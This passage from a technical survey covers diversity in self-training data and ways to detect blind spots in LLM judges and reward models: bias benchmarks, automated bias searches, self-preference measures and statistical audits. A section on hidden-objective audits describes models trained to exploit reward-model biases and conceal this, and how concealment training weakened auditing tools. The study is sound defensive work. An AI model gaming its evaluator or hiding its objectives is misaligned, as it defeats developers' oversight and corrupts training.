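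As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which means prompting a model for five answers at once, each with an estimated probability. On the poems from Tülu 3, it preserved about two thirds of the base model's variety, compared with less than a quarter for ordinary prompts. They also used it to create training data. They had two large models each write 1,000 competition mathematics questions and a third model solve them, then trained three smaller models on the solutions. The smaller models' average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with questions requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with questions requested in lists of five and to 36.1% when the lists included probabilities.

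Verbalized sampling asks a model for a list of answers with their probabilities, and the list may matter more than the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking a model for all the answers it could think of.

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, apply the idea to approaches instead of finished answers. In their tree method, the policy maps the decisions a programming problem involves, such as which algorithm and data structure to use, then picks several different paths through the tree and writes a full solution for each. No evaluator scores the branches, so a promising approach cannot be pruned. A simpler version uses verbalized sampling to list the approaches.

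They trained Qwen3-4B on problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 ordinary attempts. With four samples per problem, the tree method found correct programs for 155 of 1,833 such problems, and ordinary sampling for 42. The table shows how the trained policies did on equally hard problems from two other benchmarks:

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary sampling, 4 per problem | 0.2% | 5.2% |
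| Ordinary sampling, 64 per problem, high temperature | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Tree of approaches, 4 per problem | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| List of approaches, 4 per problem | 1.8% | 17.5% |
| Tree of approaches, incorrect programs only | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| List of approaches, incorrect programs only | 1.1% | 14.8% |

Four varied samples were far more useful than 64 ordinary ones. Even ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher led to lower coverage than the small model's own varied data (13.4% against 20.1% and 22.8%, with a longer limit on output).

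The last two rows are the most surprising, because incorrect programs lowered coverage in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. Those programs were ordinary failures on introductory problems. The incorrect programs here followed deliberately different plans for problems that the policy almost never solved, so training on them could teach the policy to try other approaches even when the details were wrong. Some of the benefit may also come from the planning itself, since every example lays out an approach before the details. With either method, correct programs still led to higher coverage than incorrect ones.

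Gurung and colleagues collected varied data only once, so it is unclear whether a policy would still come up with different approaches after several rounds. When they continued training with reinforcement learning, coverage at 64 attempts on the same hard problems rose from 15.5% to 18.0% for the policy trained with the tree and from 5.2% to 10.9% for the one trained on four ordinary samples, but fell from 17.5% to 16.0% for the one trained with the list. *PRISM* (2026) tries to prevent such losses by training a model to vary its answers on demand before reinforcement learning, and reports that this preserved diversity in mathematics and code.

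## Methods for finding an evaluator's blind spots

Generating more varied candidates helps little if the evaluator rejects the unusual ones. A developer can look for blind spots before training, while the pipeline is generating data, or afterwards in the trained policy. Problems found in early tests are the easiest to fix, because the developer doesn't have to retrain a model, but these tests mostly detect errors the developer thought to test for.

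### Edited pairs that differ in one feature

The simplest test changes a feature of an answer that doesn't affect its quality and checks whether the evaluator's verdict changes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark JudgeBiasBench, described in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, from pairs of answers that people had already compared. For most of the biases tested, a language model rewrote both answers, adding a feature such as citations to the worse one and weakening that feature in the better one.

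The benchmark covers 12 biases. Seven concern an answer's style: length, citations, attractive formatting, confidence, agreement with the user, emotional tone and concrete detail. Others concern the order of the answers, a claim that most people prefer the worse one, a phrase that presents the second answer as a reconsideration of the first, and statements of the writer's gender or race. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that the edit turns into wrong ones. It ranged from 10.2% to 42.4% across 18 evaluators, five of which appear here:

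| Evaluator | Accuracy before editing | Correct verdicts reversed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Prometheus-7B | 66.1% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 |

The last column matters because evaluators also change some verdicts for no particular reason. Claude made 384 new errors but corrected 291 old ones, so its accuracy over 4,504 pairs fell by only about 2 percentage points, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell by more than 21.

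Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to these biases. One Llama-based reward model was as accurate as the Skywork model on the unedited pairs, but the edits reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts, twice the Skywork model's share. An average can also hide a severe bias. A reward model built on Tülu 3 reversed 9.8% of its correct verdicts in the citation test, but 55.0% when the better answer began with a statement of the writer's race.

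A good result on one set of edits may not carry over to another. Citations reversed only 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on factual questions, with invented studies and scholarly jargon added to the wrong answers. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, and Gemma 4 did so 51.0% of the time, which is close to chance. A specific warning about false authority raised Opus 4.6's score to 90.6%, while a general request to review its verdict for "any systematic bias" raised it only to 80.8%.

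The test also needs human preferences as its baseline. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which looks neutral, but people preferred it only 20.9% of the time. The edit also has to favour each answer in turn, because a developer who tested only edits favouring the correct answer would mistake the bias for skill. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that cues in a code judge's prompt raised accuracy when they pointed to the correct program and lowered it when they pointed to the wrong one.

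Testing an evaluator on edited pairs costs little more than the model calls. Such a test could have caught a habit like OpenAI's models mentioning goblins, but only if someone had thought to test that word. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a reward model on 1,000 prompts and found that it scored answers containing "AI" higher than similar answers without it in 76.9% of pairs.

### Searching for biases that nobody listed

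A search can propose the features itself. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a method in which a language model reads sampled answers with their rewards and suggests features that the high-scoring ones share. Other models add or remove each feature in otherwise similar answers. The search keeps features that raise the reward but make answers worse according to a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tries variations of them over several rounds.

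They applied it to the Skywork model in the table, one of the most robust evaluators on JudgeBiasBench. The search found that on questions about politics, the reward model preferred answers with three spaces between words. It also preferred answers with invented details about events that never happened. Of the 17 candidate biases that reached the final test, 10 held up. Some preferences depended on the subject. The model favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts, so a test on mixed prompts would have missed that preference.

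The triple spacing was found partly by luck, because one sampled answer contained a typing error. Such a search can start only from features that appear in its samples and that a language model can describe. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for surface features that separate better answers from worse ones in labelled data, recovered the familiar links with length and formatting. In one subset, none of its 95 candidate features survived, and the method could not establish whether the subset had no such pattern or one that its features could not express.

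### Self-preference and weak judging

A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface*, a 2025 paper on self-preference, addressed this by subtracting a trusted score for each answer from the judge's score. Even with this correction, a judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it.

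Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two causes. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, then replaced it with another model's inferior answer:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

On one dataset, Gemma-2-9B had a 43.5% probability of picking its own inferior answers, and 22.9 points remained after the subtraction. For Llama-3.1-8B on a reading test, the subtraction reduced 33.5% to −7.6 points, meaning the model was more likely to accept other models' wrong answers than its own. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, weak judging accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found no positive effect after excluding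 two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad.

Whether a judge's errors come from self-preference or from weak judging affects the remedy. Replacing the judge with an outside model of similar ability removes self-preference but leaves the errors from weak judging.

Newer models still favour their own answers when the answer stays fixed and only the judge changes. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all eight answers to each. For each answer, they subtracted the rank its own model gave from the average rank the other seven gave. All eight models favoured themselves, placing their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average. The effect was slightly weaker when the judges were told which model wrote each answer. This method controls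 for the quality of the answer, but not for a model's views on medicine. A model that holds a mistaken belief will write it into an answer and then approve of it, which is the error that matters in self-training.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of about equal quality. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, choosing its own answer in both presentation orders in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4% for a designated answer by another model. The baseline counts each pair with either answer as the designated one, so a preference for long answers, for example, cancels out. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would therefore still appear to favour itself.

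That study used two other language models to judge which answers were equally good. Scoring quality this way cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human labels.

### Precision on real outputs

Edited pairs isolate a cause, but they don't show how many bad candidates will enter the training data. A developer needs ordinary outputs with trusted labels to estimate that. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 records of agents using websites, and six experts marked whether the agent in each one had completed its task.

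None of the 12 language-model judges tested reached 70% precision. GPT-4o came closest at 69.8%, so about 30% of the runs it accepted were failures. Judges often treated the agent's own account as true. In one case, an agent asked to buy cereal only put it in the shopping basket, but the judge reported a purchase. These judges date from early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

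The websites' official rules made the opposite error. Their precision was 83.8%, but they accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. For instance, a rule that required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" rejected a full sentence containing it. If 30% of all runs succeed, those rates imply that about one rejected run in six was a success. On one set of websites, the rules also reversed the experts' ranking of two agents. The rules gave Qwen2.5-VL 29.5% and GPT-4o 25.6%, while the experts gave Qwen2.5-VL 33.3% and GPT-4o 42.3%.

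This kind of test can reveal errors that nobody anticipated, but it needs expert time, and its results become outdated when the policy or the tasks change. Precision depends on how often the policy succeeds, as the survivor formula shows, and it also varies by task. GPT-4o's precision ranged from 63.0% on visual tasks to 94.6% on simple office tasks. A developer should therefore label new outputs after either change.

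### Auditing the discarded branches

Once the pipeline is running, a developer can check whether a tree search is discarding good solutions. The audit has three steps:

1. Save a random sample of the branches at the moment the search discards them.
2. Let the policy continue each one to a final answer, without the evaluator.
3. Check the results with an independent source, such as an answer key, a set of trusted tests or a human expert.

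Suppose the developer checks 300 discarded branches and finds no valid one. If a share *p* of all discarded branches were valid, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)^300. Setting it to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the valid share is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of branches checked.

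If the sample does contain valid branches, the Wilson interval, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues use for their error rates, gives the range. With *x* the observed share, *n* the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

[ *x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Six valid branches out of 300 is 2%, and the interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%.

A small share of the discarded branches can be a large share of the valid solutions. Suppose a search keeps 500 branches, of which 400 are valid, and discards 9,500. If just under 1% of the discarded branches were valid, the search would have lost up to 94 valid solutions, or 19% of all the valid ones. Finding no valid solutions in the sample of 300 discarded branches does not rule that out.

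The policy may also fail to finish a valid branch. If it finishes valid branches 30% of the time and the audit allows one attempt per branch, the upper limit on the valid share rises from 1% to 3.3%. With eight attempts per branch, the limit falls to about 1.1%. More attempts also produce more lucky guesses, so someone should read the reasoning in any solution that reaches the right answer.

### A separate sample for each rare kind

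A random sample provides almost no information about a rare kind of solution. Suppose one in 500 discarded programs is recursive, and the evaluator wrongly rejects every correct recursive program. A sample of 300 discarded programs has a 55% chance of containing no recursive ones (0.998^300). In that case, the audit would find no problem even though the evaluator had removed all correct recursive programs from the training data.

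A developer would have to sample about 150,000 discarded programs at random to get 300 recursive ones. It takes far less work to have a simple script pick out the recursive programs and then draw 300 from those. If none of the 300 is valid, the 1% limit applies to recursive programs specifically. However, the developer has to choose the kinds of program in advance, so a kind that nobody has named gets no sample of its own.

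With an answer key, the audit needs only computing time. Without one, people have to label the answers. Labelling 300 answers would cost $750 to $1,125 under the assumptions Yang, Hu and colleagues use (three people per answer, two to three minutes each, $25 an hour). Specialists would cost more.

### Where to spend human labels

Developers with a limited budget for human labels can be misled if they have people check a judge only on a representative sample and then trust it elsewhere, as Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. Suppose a judge overrates longer answers by 10 percentage points on cooking questions and underrates them by 10 points on legal ones. In an even mixture, the errors cancel out. If the pipeline collects mostly legal comparisons because they look more informative, the judge's labels will train the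 reward model to underrate longer legal answers.

One method estimates people's preferences and the judge's departures from them together. It prioritizes comparisons that would still be informative about human preferences after allowing for the judge's likely error, with extra weight on those that would change the resulting policy. In tests with 17 judges on human comparisons of chatbots, it reduced the policy's estimated loss by 29.1% relative to a similar method that ignored judge error when choosing comparisons. It needs earlier comparisons labelled by both people and the judge, and it can do worse than the similar method if it learns the judge's errors badly.

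A simpler rule is to have people label only the cases on which several judges disagree. This requires fewer labels, but it misses the cases on which all the judges make the same mistake. Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimous and wrong, so people should also label a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

### Comparing one model version with the next

After training, a developer can give the old and new policies the same prompts and measure features of their answers, such as word use, headings, length or choice of algorithm. If a feature rises sharply, the evaluator may have rewarded it. The developer could then test whether the evaluator favours that feature by comparing outputs with and without it, as OpenAI did with the word "goblin". A sharp fall may also reveal a method that the evaluator has been discarding.

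Detecting a change by counting takes many more answers when the habit is rare. A developer needs about 550 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 8% of answers at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 0.05% to 0.1%, the developer needs about 47,000. Testing 1,000 words at the 5% level would also produce around 50 false alarms, so a broad search needs a stricter threshold and still more answers.

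### The audit for hidden objectives

Feature counts cover only features that someone has listed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether investigators could discover what a model had learned without such a list. They trained a model on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, then trained it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

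Three teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. A developer auditing its own policy has the same access if it kept the data from every round.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and preference pairs. They left five of the biases out of the preference training, but the model learned to exploit those too. The model almost never admitted its objective after being trained to conceal it, even under persistent questioning. One internal feature was active when the model exploited biases, for example by recommending films or adding needless decimals. It also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers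 were unsure whether it would have helped an audit team.

The experiment is harder than an ordinary audit in one respect, because the policy was taught to hide its habits, which self-training does not normally do. It is easier in another, because the habits were odd and the training documents spelled them out. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models and 14 implanted behaviours. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts when it used only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when it used the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue.

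Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. The gain was modest for models that had learned from examples, as self-trained policies do, and it largely disappeared after the stronger of two kinds of concealment training. The investigator reliably found habits that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery. Automated audits of this kind are easy to repeat, but a failed search is weak evidence that a policy has no learned bias.

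### Checks that share the evaluator's errors

If an evaluator accepts 100 wrong answers and the model checking them also accepts 60 of them, the audit can find at most 40 of the errors. Repeating the audit with a larger sample makes the estimate of those 40 more precise but still doesn't reveal the other 60. Rao and colleagues saw a gap of this kind when their judges found at most about half as many errors as the mathematicians did.

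Several of the tests above have this weakness. For most of its biases, JudgeBiasBench kept an edited pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice still matched the original human choice. This removed pairs whose quality had really changed, but also any pair in which the edit wrongly changed Gemini's choice. Of 500 pairs made to test length, only 291 remained. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy count a preference as a bias only if Claude disfavors the feature, so their search cannot find a bias that Claude and the reward model share. *RewardExplainer* (2026) avoids this in a similar search by keeping only cases in which the reward model's choice differed from people's.

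The most useful checks get their answers in a different way from the evaluator. Examples are Zhou's hidden answer key, running a program, and the final score of a Go game that an adversary has to win. Human labels are also independent of the model, but less so for style, because people can also prefer long or familiar text.

A developer can estimate how much a check misses by planting known errors and counting how many the check finds. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested their search this way, using artificial biases. The resulting detection rate applies to errors like the planted ones, which have to be of a kind the developer already knows about.
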